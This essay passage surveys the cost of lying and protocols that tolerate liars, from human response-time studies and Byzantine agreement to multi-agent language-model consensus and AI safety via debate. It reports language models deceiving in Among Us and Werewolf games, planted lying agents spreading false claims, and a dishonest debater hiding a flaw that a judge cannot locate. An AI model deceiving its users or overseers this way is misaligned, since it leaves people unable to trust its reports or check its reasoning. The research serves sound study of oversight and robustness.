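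Lying is also unusually easy in a vote. The voter only has to foresee the effect of his ballot. Officials count every valid ballot, so he does not need to be believable, remember an earlier story or answer questions.

### How long people take to lie

Psychologists often measure the effort of lying by response time. In a typical experiment, a signal tells participants whether to answer a simple question truthfully or falsely, and they answer by pressing a key. Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues (2017), in *Lying Takes Time*, pooled 114 such studies with 3,307 participants and found that people take longer to lie than to tell the truth. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* calls the difference in time large, but objects that the participants did not decide for themselves whether to lie.

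Part of the delay may come from following the instruction to lie. In *Telling Lies*, Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) showed participants a coloured square and had them name its colour or claim it was a different one. Lying slowed participants more when the experimenters told them to lie than when they chose to. It also slowed them more when they could choose from several lies than when they had only one.

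The delay shrinks in more natural conversation. When people speak in whole sentences, liars take only slightly longer than honest speakers to begin (about a fifth of a standard deviation). Liars who have had time to prepare can do much of the work before they are timed, and the difference is then no longer statistically significant.

Other evidence suggests that effort does discourage some lies. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants reported the outcome of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. Those with a demanding second task reported honestly, while those with an easier one often exaggerated. But they also report that in economic games where a lie pays and nobody can detect it, typically 36–44% of messages are lies. Across many experiments, a small group lies almost always and a large group almost never. Conscience is a likelier explanation for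 this split than effort, because the effort of a simple lie can hardly differ enough between people to produce it.

### Designing a lie for a particular listener

Oey and colleagues studied the content of lies to learn what a liar is computing, which can't be inferred from a delay of a fraction of a second. In their first experiment, 212 students played against a computer that they believed was another person. The sender draws ten marbles from a box, sees how many are red and reports a number. The receiver sees only the box, and accepts the report or calls it a lie. In one version of the game, the sender earns a point for each red marble she reports, and the receiver earns one for each of the remaining marbles. If he catches a lie, he gains 5 points and she loses 5. If he accuses her falsely, he earns 5 points fewer than he otherwise would have.

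The players aimed to win by as many points as possible. A sender who draws four red marbles and says so ends the round 2 points behind if the receiver accepts her claim. If she claims seven instead, she ends it 4 ahead if he accepts and 10 behind if he does not, so the lie is worth telling if the chance of detection is below 43%. If she draws seven and claims ten, also an exaggeration of three, the threshold is only 30%, because the truth would already put her 4 points ahead.

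The receiver has thresholds too. He should call a report of seven a lie if he thinks there is more than a 26% chance that it is a lie. For a report of two, the threshold is 56%. To estimate the chance, he has to consider what a sender would say in each case, while the sender has to consider what the receiver will accept.

The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. They lied more often when the truth was less favourable, and they adjusted the size of their lies to what was in the box:

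| Red marbles in the box | Average false report, sender earns from red | Report receivers accepted most readily, sender earns from red | Average false report, sender earns from blue | Report receivers accepted most readily, sender earns from blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 2.52 | 3.64 | 5.36 |
| 50% | 5.48 | 3.61 | 5.00 | 6.64 |
| 80% | 6.33 | 4.59 | 5.52 | 7.05 |

The averages for false reports are estimates for a sender who drew five red marbles. In the first row, senders who earned from red marbles reported slightly fewer than they had drawn, against their apparent interest. Some of these low reports may be mistakes, because Oey and colleagues counted every false report as a lie. A sender might also reasonably fear that nobody would believe the truth, since with 20% red marbles, a draw of five or more happens only about 3% of the time.

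These results do not show whose beliefs the liar uses, because both players saw the same box. In the second experiment, 258 students played a version in which the receiver saw only some of the marbles through a window, while the sender saw all of them, including those in the window. For example, 20% of the marbles in the whole box might be red, but 80% of those in the window.

Senders based the size of their lies more on what the receiver saw through the window than on what they themselves knew about the whole box. The first explained about 12% of the variation in the size of lies, and the second explained 0.3%. Senders also lied more often when the window made red marbles look common, which suggests that they recognised when the receiver would be easier to deceive. But they could not completely set aside their own knowledge. When asked what the receiver believed, they gave answers that leaned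 somewhat towards what they themselves could see.

Ordinary students can thus manage the first of the liar's tasks, at least in a game with eleven possible reports. They needed only a few steps of reasoning about each other. Oey and colleagues conclude that liars and listeners both reasoned at least two levels deep, but their data do not show how much deeper the players could go. Each round started afresh, so nobody had to remember a lie or defend it later.

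### Formal complexity and human effort

If computational complexity measures how much effort a lie takes, people should take longer over lies that are formally harder. No experiment appears to have shown this. In a 2020 review of the field, van Ditmarsch and colleagues think that the logical and cognitive sides of lying are probably connected, but say the connections are challenging to reveal because the disciplines use such different assumptions and methods.

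The experiments by Williams and colleagues come closest to testing whether the measure applies to people, because participants took longer to lie when they had more possible lies to choose from. But complexity theory describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger without limit, and experiments with one, two or three possible lies can't establish a growth rate. A proper test would need lies of increasing size, some from a family of problems that is formally easy and some from one that is formally hard. If the measure applies to people, response times should rise much faster on the hard family. The test would also have to rule out shortcuts, such as borrowing a real memory, because a liar who uses one is no longer solving the hard problem.

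Part of the difficulty lies in logic, where van Ditmarsch says it is unclear how to measure the complexity of a conversation that may contain lies. Until someone works that out, psychologists have no formal prediction to test.

### Language models in hidden-role games

Computer programs have different limits from people. A language model can reread the whole conversation before each reply, so it can easily keep track of what it told to whom, as long as the conversation fits in its input. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also mention Ştefan Sarkadi's warning that designers could give artificial agents more than the two orders of theory of mind that people usually need to lie and detect lies.

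Keeping a lie consistent may still take a model extra text and computing time. *The Consistency Tax*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would measure this by questioning a model repeatedly in two conditions, one where it tells the truth and one where it defends an assigned lie. The measure would need a control for honest but unfamiliar answers, because a model may also write more when it explains something complicated.

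Hidden-role games test both lying and lie detection. In Among Us, a few impostors secretly kill the other players, called crewmates, who discuss what they have seen and vote to eject suspects. For the paper *Among Us* (2025), Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had 18 language models play the game and rated each model separately as an impostor and as a crewmate. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, were comparatively much better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

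This suggests that the skill of lying grows faster with capability than the skill of detecting lies, but the game may exaggerate the difference. Crewmates win or lose as a group, and one who identifies the impostor still has to persuade the others, so her skill affects the result less than an impostor's does. The 18 models all date from 2025 or earlier, and comparing them at one time gives weaker evidence about growth than comparing successive versions would.

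*WOLF* (2025) uses the similar game Werewolf to separate the two skills more directly. After each statement, the speaker records whether it was honest and the other players rate how deceptive it seemed. The werewolves, the hidden killers, made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns. The other players' judgments were right about 52% of the time, close to the 54% that people average when judging filmed strangers. But their suspicion of werewolves rose over the rounds, from about 52% to more than 60%, while their suspicion of ordinary villagers settled at around 45%.

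The rise fits the idea that a lie becomes harder to keep up as a conversation goes on. But players in later rounds also know who has died and how everyone has voted, so werewolves might look guiltier by then even if they stay just as consistent.

### When difficulty protects the listener

A liar can limit the work of lying in several ways. He chooses the subject and the moment, so he can pick a lie that is easy to defend and prepare it in advance. He can stop searching at the first plan that works, whereas a listener who wants to be certain has to rule out every way someone might be deceiving her. Secret messages particularly help him because he knows which ones he has sent, while an outsider like Dave may have to allow for every combination.

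Questions shift the work back to the liar. Asking them takes the listener little effort, but he has to keep every answer consistent with all the previous ones. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of exposing him, five questions would expose him 41% of the time, ten 65% and twenty 88%. Questions work best if he could not foresee them and the listener can compare his answers with something he does not control. He can defend himself by being vague or claiming to have forgotten, so questioning is most useful on matters that an honest speaker would be sure to remember.

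But honest speakers make mistakes too. If each of their answers has a 2% chance of looking like a lie, 18% of them will look guilty after ten questions. If 10% of all speakers are liars, only 28% of those who look guilty are lying. Asking more questions catches more liars but also puts more honest speakers under suspicion.

A difficulty therefore protects the listener only if it affects mainly liars. Giving a speaker a second task to do while he talks was supposed to do this, since lying already takes more effort. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues tested the idea in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* by pooling 21 studies with 792 participants. Lies took longer than truths with or without the second task, but the task did not widen the gap and, if anything, narrowed it by slowing the honest answers. Asking a speaker to tell his story in reverse order looks more promising. In one experiment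 that van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe, liars who did so spoke more slowly, gave fewer details and made more errors than honest speakers. A liar who has rehearsed his story from beginning to end has to reconstruct it to tell it in reverse, while an honest speaker can work backwards through a memory.

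## Protocols that tolerate a limited number of lies

A listener can sometimes work out the truth without judging who is lying. Suppose three clerks each look up Mark's balance, and two report 300 dollars while the third reports 800. If the manager knows that at most one of them is wrong, she can conclude that he has 300 dollars. This works whether the third clerk lied or misread the screen.

Van Ditmarsch suggests further research on how robust communication procedures are when there are a few liars or a few lies. Mathematicians and computer scientists had already studied both cases. Their protocols fix in advance who asks or tells whom what, and how to combine the answers. These protocols are guaranteed to work whichever statements are lies, as long as there are not too many lies. However, the listeners need extra questions or messages, even if nobody lies.

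### Finding a number despite a few lies

In the Rényi-Ulam game, a responder thinks of a number from 1 to *N*, and a questioner must find it with yes-or-no questions. The responder may lie a limited number of times. Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam proposed the game independently, and Ulam asked how many questions it takes to find one of a million numbers if one answer may be a lie.

Without lies, 20 questions are enough. Nineteen answers can distinguish only 2^19 = 524,288 numbers, and twenty can distinguish 1,048,576.

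To see how many more questions a lie costs, fix the questioner's strategy, including how each question depends on the earlier answers. Call a list of which answers are lies a lie pattern. The secret number and the lie pattern together determine the whole sequence of answers, and two different combinations never produce the same sequence:

- If the numbers differ, the same answers would leave the questioner unable to tell them apart, so the strategy would fail.
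- If the number is the same but the lie patterns differ, consider the first answer that is a lie in only one of them. All earlier answers were the same, so the question is too, and the responder says "yes" in one case and "no" in the other.

There are only 2^q sequences of *q* yes-or-no answers, so a strategy with *q* questions can work only if

```
N × number of lie patterns  ≤  2^q
```

If at most one answer is a lie, there are *q* + 1 patterns, because either no answer is a lie or one of the *q* answers is. For a million numbers this gives:

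```
24 questions:   1,000,000 × 25 = 25,000,000   >   2^24 = 16,777,216
25 questions:   1,000,000 × 26 = 26,000,000   ≤   2^25 = 33,554,432
```

So 24 questions are too few. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it does not prove that 25 are enough. With three numbers and at most one lie, for example, four questions satisfy it (3 × 5 = 15, which is below 16), but the questioner needs five. Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 questions are enough for a million numbers.

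Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, give a strategy that is easy to follow. The questioner first asks about each of the number's 20 binary digits. One candidate, which we can call A, then fits all the answers, and up to 20 others fit all but one. Five questions remain:

| Question | "Is your number one of these?" | Left after "yes" | Left after "no" |
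|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | A and 11 others | A and those 11 | 10 candidates, 4 questions |
| 22 | A and 4 of the 11 | A and those 4 | 8 candidates, 3 questions |
| 23 | A and 1 of the 4 | A and that one | 4 candidates, 2 questions |
| 24 | A | A | 2 candidates, 1 question |

After a "no", the responder has already lied once, whichever remaining candidate is correct. All further answers must be true, so the questioner can find the number by repeatedly halving the set of candidates. This takes far fewer questions than asking about every digit twice, and a third time when the answers differ, which can take 41 questions.

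Each further lie allowed adds about four questions. By the counting condition, the questioner needs at least 29 questions if two answers may be lies and 33 if three may be. Restricting the kind of question also increases the number needed. *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle*, a 2023 paper on a related problem, cites a strategy for one lie that only asks whether the number is below some value. The formula for that strategy gives about 35 questions for a million numbers.

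The five extra questions guard against a lie, and the questioner commits to them before knowing whether there will be one. In the ordinary 20-question search, a single lie nearly always leads to the wrong number. If getting a wrong number is 200 times as bad as asking one more question, the five extra questions are worth asking when the chance of a lie is above 2.5%.

### Three generals and one liar

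Liars are harder to cope with when they can lie as often as they like and tell different listeners different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe generals who surround an enemy city and communicate only by messenger. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may send any messages they like. The honest generals want a method that guarantees two things:

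1. All honest lieutenants follow the same order.
2. If the commander is honest, they follow the order he sent.

The generals stand for the parts of a computer system, where a broken part may send conflicting data to the others. Lamport has explained that he presented the problem as a story because stories attract attention.

If messages are unsigned, no method works for three generals when one of them may be a liar. Consider two situations:

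| | Lieutenant 2 is the liar | The commander is the liar |
|---|---|---|
| The commander tells Lieutenant 1 | "Attack" | "Attack" |
| The commander tells Lieutenant 2 | "Attack" | "Retreat" |
| Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 | "He told me to retreat" | "He told me to retreat" |

Lieutenant 1 hears the same messages in both situations, so he must act the same way in both. If Lieutenant 2 is the liar, the commander is honest, so Lieutenant 1 must obey the order to attack. Lieutenant 1 therefore also attacks if the commander is the liar. In that situation Lieutenant 2 is honest, has an order to retreat, and hears from Lieutenant 1 that the order was to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the commander and retreat, so the two honest lieutenants act differently.

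The result extends to larger groups, where coping with *f* liars takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals. Suppose a method allowed six generals to cope with two liars. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the six parts. One liar among the three would control only two parts, so the method would still work, and three generals would have coped with one liar. That is impossible, so no such method exists.

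Lamport and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for approximate agreement, where the generals only need to attack within ten minutes of one another.

### Passing on the order

Among four generals, the three honest ones can agree on a plan even if the fourth lies. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, and each tells the other two what he received. Each lieutenant then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard, or retreats if there is no majority.

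If the commander orders an attack and Lieutenant 3 lies about it, Lieutenant 1 hears "attack", "attack" and "retreat", so he attacks. He cannot tell whether Lieutenant 3 is lying or the commander told Lieutenant 3 to retreat, but he doesn't need to know. If the commander is the liar, all three lieutenants are honest, so they end up with the same three orders and make the same decision.

With two liars, a lying lieutenant can give his colleagues different accounts of the order he received. This is the original problem again, with the lieutenant as the commander. Lamport and colleagues therefore define the algorithm in terms of itself:

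```
OM(0):   The commander sends an order, and each lieutenant follows it.

OM(f):   1. The commander sends an order to each lieutenant.
         2. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received to the
            other lieutenants, acting as the commander in OM(f − 1).
         3. Each lieutenant follows the majority of the orders he now has.
```

If the commander is a liar, at most f − 1 lieutenants are too. There are at least 3f lieutenants, which is enough for OM(f − 1) to give all the honest ones the same list of orders. If the commander is honest, up to f lieutenants may be liars, one more than OM(f − 1) is designed for. But honest lieutenants then outnumber liars by at least two to one, and Lamport and colleagues prove that the true reports still form a majority.

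The number of messages grows quickly:

```
4 generals, 1 liar:       3 + 3×2                        =     9
7 generals, 2 liars:      6 + 6×5 + 6×5×4                =   156
10 generals, 3 liars:     9 + 9×8 + 9×8×7 + 9×8×7×6      = 3,609
```

Lieutenants who simply trusted the commander would need only 3, 6 or 9 messages. If all seven generals want to share what they have seen and then vote, they have to run the algorithm once for each general, which takes 1,092 messages in total.

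Later algorithms need far less communication. In 1998, Juan Garay and Yoram Moses published one that tolerates as many liars in as few rounds, with communication that grows only polynomially with the number of agents. Lamport and Fischer proved in *Byzantine Generals and Transaction Commit Protocols* that no algorithm can always finish in fewer than f + 1 rounds, even when failures are more benign than lying.

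### Signed messages

Three generals cannot agree because a lieutenant can misreport what the commander told him. Unforgeable signatures prevent this. Suppose the commander sends a signed "attack" to one lieutenant and a signed "retreat" to the other. When the lieutenants compare messages, both see that he signed conflicting orders, so they know he is the liar. They then both follow a rule fixed in advance for this case, such as retreating. If the commander is honest, a lying lieutenant can withhold the order but cannot produce a different one.

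With signatures, a group of any size can tolerate any number of liars. Let *f* be the maximum number of liars. A lieutenant who receives an order he has not seen before adds his signature and sends it on, until *f* lieutenants have signed it. If the commander is a liar, at most *f* − 1 lieutenants are liars, so at least one of the *f* signers is honest and has sent the order to everyone else. All honest lieutenants therefore end up with the same set of orders. For seven generals and two liars, an honest commander's order takes 36 messages with signatures and 156 without, because each lieutenant passes a signed order on only once.

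Signatures also help agents cope with missing connections. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, restate the classical condition that, when messages are unsigned, the number of liars must be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would disconnect it. With signatures, the honest agents only need to be able to reach one another through other honest agents.

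Lamport and colleagues point out that no signature is strictly unforgeable, since a liar could produce the right data by luck. Cryptography protects against a deliberate forger by making a valid signature take too much computation to find. Computational difficulty hinders the liar here, but only if nearly every signature is hard to forge. A liar can also copy an old signed message, so agents who use the protocol repeatedly have to number their messages.

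### What the protocols assume

The guarantees hold only if the number of liars or lies stays within a limit that the agents know in advance. If two of three lieutenants are lying, the third hears "attack" from an honest commander and "retreat" from the other two lieutenants, and he disobeys the commander with no sign that anything is wrong. In the number game, if up to half of the answers may be lies, no number of questions is enough to distinguish even two numbers, because the responder can make half of the answers fit one number and half fit the other.

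Designers have to estimate the limit from how often agents fail, and the estimate depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose that the algorithm is designed to tolerate two faulty agents out of seven, even if they coordinate their lies, and that each agent has a 5% chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the chance that more than two agents are faulty at once is about 0.4%. If all seven run on the same language model and a flaw in it affects them all together, the chance is 5%.

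The protocols guarantee agreement but not truth. If a lying commander orders an attack that he knows will fail, the lieutenants still satisfy both conditions by all attacking. Lamport and colleagues cite a faulty radar in a missile defence system. Their algorithm can ensure only that every processor uses the same reading, so they recommend having several radars as well.

Taking a majority vote across several sources again assumes that the sources are independent. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) calculates that for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time, it needs 17 independent opinions that each have a 65% chance of being right. If all 17 agents repeat the same source, the majority is right only 65% of the time.

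### Can language models agree?

The classical results assume that honest agents follow the algorithm exactly. Language models given only the goal do much worse. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a number from 0 to 50 and asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 to settle on one of their starting numbers within 50 rounds. The task gave no agent a reason to prefer one number over another. Even without liars, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%, and groups of 16 did worse than groups of 4.

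When there were no liars, a fixed rule would have solved the task. Every agent saw the same proposals, so they could all have adopted the lowest number from the first round. Instead, the models had to guess in each round what the others would do. A group of 16 that fails to agree in 50 rounds sends 12,000 messages.

When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four liars to eight honest agents, the liars mostly prevented agreement and seldom brought about a false one. In groups without liars, merely warning the agents that there might be some reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. The liars had to send everyone the same message, so they could not tell different agents different things, as the traitor does in the three-generals problem.

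Anand and Pappas had 15 honest agents, running on a small Llama model, try to agree on a number while lying agents pushed for high or low values. The honest agents often failed to agree, even when there were few enough liars for a classical algorithm to succeed. Anand and Pappas then added part of a classical protocol, a filter that removes the *f* highest and *f* lowest proposals before an agent sees the rest. If there are at most *f* liars, every remaining number falls within the range of the honest proposals. With the filter, the agents agreed in nearly every run.

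The filter also worked when it assumed six liars and there were fewer:

| Actual liars | Agreement without filter | Agreement with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs. The filter helped even when nobody was lying, so part of its benefit must come from giving the models a narrower range of numbers to choose from. The liars were also easy to filter out, because they aimed for the extremes and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a subtler liar could propose numbers inside the honest range. If the agents were estimating a fact, such a filter could also remove the only report from an agent that had checked it.

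### How false claims spread through a group

When agents work on a task together, one agent's error can become part of the next agent's work. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7% in systems where agents work in a chain, 10.5% where they discuss as equals, and 5.5% where one agent oversees others who discuss. An agent in a chain sees only the answer it receives, so it can't compare several versions as an overseeing agent can.

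The comparison covers only two systems of each kind, and the faulty agent didn't have the same job in all of them. In the chains it wrote the code, while in one of the systems with an agent at the top it was one of two debaters. The task mattered about as much as the structure, since performance fell by 22.6% in programming and 4.7% in translation. Huang and colleagues recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in two of the more vulnerable systems by telling agents to challenge the messages they received and adding an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages.

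More connections give a false claim more routes. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) notes that groups in which everyone talks to everyone agree quickly but are vulnerable to hostile members. Niu and colleagues measured the effect by planting a false claim in one of six agents running on grok-4.3, with tasks set in invented worlds:

| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours who adopted the claim directly | Share of neighbours who adopted it | Share of other agents who adopted it in the end |
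|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% | 33% |

An agent was as likely to adopt the claim from a neighbour in a dense network as in a sparse one, but more agents heard it in a dense network. The last column comes from only 12 of the 36 tasks.

Removing connections also deprives agents of correct information. Niu and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a mathematical model of 32 agents who each take a majority vote of their own opinion and their neighbours'. An agent needs 16 neighbours to reach the 17 opinions in their calculation. A false claim starts to multiply if each agent who holds it passes it on to more than one other on average. Suppose each connection exposes the neighbour to the claim 0.12 times on average before the sender is corrected:

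| Chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim | New adopters per agent with 16 neighbours | Number of neighbours that meets both aims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2 in 3 | 1.28 | None |

If agents are too credulous, no network can be accurate enough without letting errors spread. This happens because each added connection carries extra messages. If each agent had a fixed number of messages to divide among its neighbours, adding neighbours would not make a new error more likely to multiply. The numbers in this model are illustrative, and the experiment with grok-4.3 measured how the false claim spread but not how much the connections improved accuracy.

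### When most of the group is wrong

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven language models can tolerate six faulty members, where the classical limit is two. Fully connected groups correctly answered 9 of 10 mathematics questions and 8 of 10 questions about whether a request was safe to answer.

These results do not contradict the theorem, because the six "malicious" agents were weaker models that made mistakes without trying to mislead anyone. On the mathematics questions, they were right more than half the time before any discussion. A capable model could also work out the answers to the questions, whereas a lieutenant cannot work out what the commander told somebody else. The group got 9 of the 10 safety questions right when the strong model was at the centre of a star network, where it could reach everyone directly,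 and 1 when a weak model was at the centre.

An ordinary majority vote would overrule a lone agent who is right, so designers have proposed giving some votes more weight. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe a leader-based system that weights votes by reputation. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) notes that several lying leaders in a row would force the group into resource-intensive new elections.

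Zheng and colleagues instead weight votes by confidence. When they asked the models how confident they were, groups with six weak members got only 2 to 4 of the 10 safety questions right. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* objects that such a vote assumes liars will report their confidence honestly, and proposes that the receiver of a message estimate it instead. When Zheng and colleagues estimated confidence from the models' internal activations, the groups got all 10 right. But this requires access to the activations of every agent, including the liars, and a program trained on answers already marked right or wrong. The method works because the program predicts which answers are correct, so the group no longer depends on most of its members being honest.

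## Making claims cheap to check

A listener can rely on a majority vote to overrule liars only if several speakers know the answer and most of them are honest. With a single speaker, she can ask for something that makes his claim easy to check. As in the invoice example, easier checks can also make lying rarer.

### Certificates

Suppose a speaker claims that 8,633 is not a prime number. A listener could test this by dividing 8,633 by each prime in turn, and would find a divisor at the 24th prime, 89. If the speaker also says that 8,633 = 89 × 97, the listener only has to do one multiplication. Computer scientists call the two factors a certificate, which is extra information that lets a listener verify a claim quickly. Every correct "yes" answer to a problem in NP has such a certificate.

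If a speaker claims that a number is composite and gives two smaller factors as a certificate, the listener can check the claim by multiplying them. She doesn't have to judge whether the speaker is honest, because a prime number has no such factors. If honest speakers can easily supply certificates, she can reject every claim that comes without one and will seldom reject a true claim.

Often only one side of a question has a short certificate. A suspect can show that his story is consistent by describing one situation in which everything he said is true. To show that the story is inconsistent, a detective may have to rule out every possible situation, and nobody knows a general way to give a short proof of this.

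### Settling a disputed calculation

Suppose a bank pays two contractors, A and B, to run the same calculation of a million steps, and they report different results. The bank cannot afford to repeat the calculation, but it can carry out any single step. It asks both contractors what their computer's memory contained after step 500,000. If the answers match, the contractors diverged somewhere in the second half. If not, they had already diverged in the first half. The bank then asks about the middle of the disputed half, and so on. If B falsified step 700,000, the first questions go like this:

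| Step the bank asks about | Do the answers match? | Disputed stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Yes | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 750,000 | No | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| 625,000 | Yes | 625,000 to 750,000 |

Since 2^20 = 1,048,576, it takes at most 20 questions to narrow the dispute to one step. The contractors then agree about the memory after step 699,999 and disagree about it after step 700,000. The bank runs step 700,000 itself and sees that B is wrong.

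The memory may be too large to send 20 times, so the contractors send fingerprints of it instead. A fingerprint is a short number computed from the data so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) arranges the fingerprints in a tree, where each one is computed from the two below it. The judge starts at the top and follows a branch on which the two contractors differ until it reaches a single block of data. If a contractor's fingerprint doesn't match the two below it, the judge has already caught that contractor lying. The contractors commit to their fingerprints before the questioning starts, so neither can adapt its story to the other's answers.

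*Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak judge with competing experts to work that Uriel Feige and colleagues began in the 1980s. Ran Canetti and colleagues later developed such protocols for calculations that a client hands to servers it does not trust. One of their protocols is used commercially to give competing agents a reason to be truthful.

The bank could also demand a certificate with every result. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes cryptographic proofs that take much less work to check than the original calculation, but can take far more work to produce. Other systems accept a result unless somebody challenges it within a set time, and check it only if there is a dispute.

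The method depends above all on one of the two contractors being honest. If both report the same false result, perhaps because they collude or run the same faulty software, there is no dispute and the bank accepts it. Where results stand unless someone challenges them, the honest party also has to object before the deadline.

Each step of the calculation must also have a single correct outcome, or two honest contractors could disagree. Finally, both contractors have to start from the same data. If they disagree about an account's starting balance, the halving traces the dispute back to that figure, and the bank has to look it up.

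### From calculations to debates

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems in a similar way on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument rather than everything that could be said about every destination.

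The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues support with an argument from complexity theory. The PSPACE-complete game of setting switches illustrates the argument. Working out which player can always win is hard, but a judge who watches two perfect players only has to evaluate the formula once, on the final setting.

A judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate between perfect players. If a single speaker supplies a certificate instead, the judge can settle only problems in NP. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

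In a real debate, a liar might win because refuting him takes too much computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In one of them, the first debater writes out a complete argument, the second points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

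People may disagree about whether a step is right, so another version has the first debater predict what share of people would accept it. In one example, an AI system reviews studies of caffeine and learning. It leaves out one study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of people would agree. If its opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and the system wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

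The number of people the judge must ask depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in such predictions, not on the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge must ask roughly 20 million people even if the conclusion is no more sensitive than a single human judgment. Theorists seldom try to minimise such constants, so a practical version might need far fewer people. The guarantee also requires debaters who can predict human judgments accurately, and an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time.

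### Flaws that nobody can locate

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 on debates with human debaters and judges. According to *Debate Update*, BlueDot Narrated's audio version of their report, a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use prime numbers to illustrate how a liar can make a false claim hard to find. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. A liar says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. His opponent knows that at least one of these ten claims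 is false, but not which. If she challenges a true claim, she loses, and if she picks a false one, he divides that range into ten more and she has to guess again. In this example she could show the judge the result of the quick test instead, but other arguments may have no such shortcut.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate with different roles, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw:

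1. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each combination of true and false claims is.
3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the procedure with that claim, until they reach one that the judge can check.

Suppose for simplicity that exactly one of the ten claims about factors is false. The estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being the only false one. These estimates imply that the number is certainly not prime, even though each claim is 90% likely to be true. If the prover can't locate the false claim either, it will probably pick a true one, and the estimator will have been off by only 10 percentage points. The prover gains little because its reward depends on the size of the error. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the error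 shrinks to about 1 point.

This protection can also hurt an honest prover, because a dishonest estimator can say the same about ten true claims. The designer therefore has to decide in advance how fragile an argument may be. To measure fragility, suppose that each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, and let ρ be the smallest number for which the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. If the conclusion needs all ten claims to be true, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4. An honest prover whose argument has a ρ above the limit may lose even though the argument is correct.

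The honest prover is also guaranteed less reward when its argument is fragile. With *d* rounds of division, its guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1). For three rounds, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. The estimator's work contains a factor of 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of smaller claims per round. For ten claims, this factor is about a billion, so the prover has to divide its argument into only a few claims at a time. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the first version's definition of stability.

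Trained systems may not learn the strategies that the theorem describes. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), language models trained on this game settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies protocols with a single prover for calculations that consult human judgment. With only one prover, the judge does not have to assume that one of two debaters is honest.

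### Experiments with human and AI judges

In a first test in 2018, Irving and colleagues used a program as the judge and showed it only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Letting two debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy at identifying the digit from 59.4% to 88.9%. Unlike debaters who argue in words, however, these debaters could not make up their evidence.

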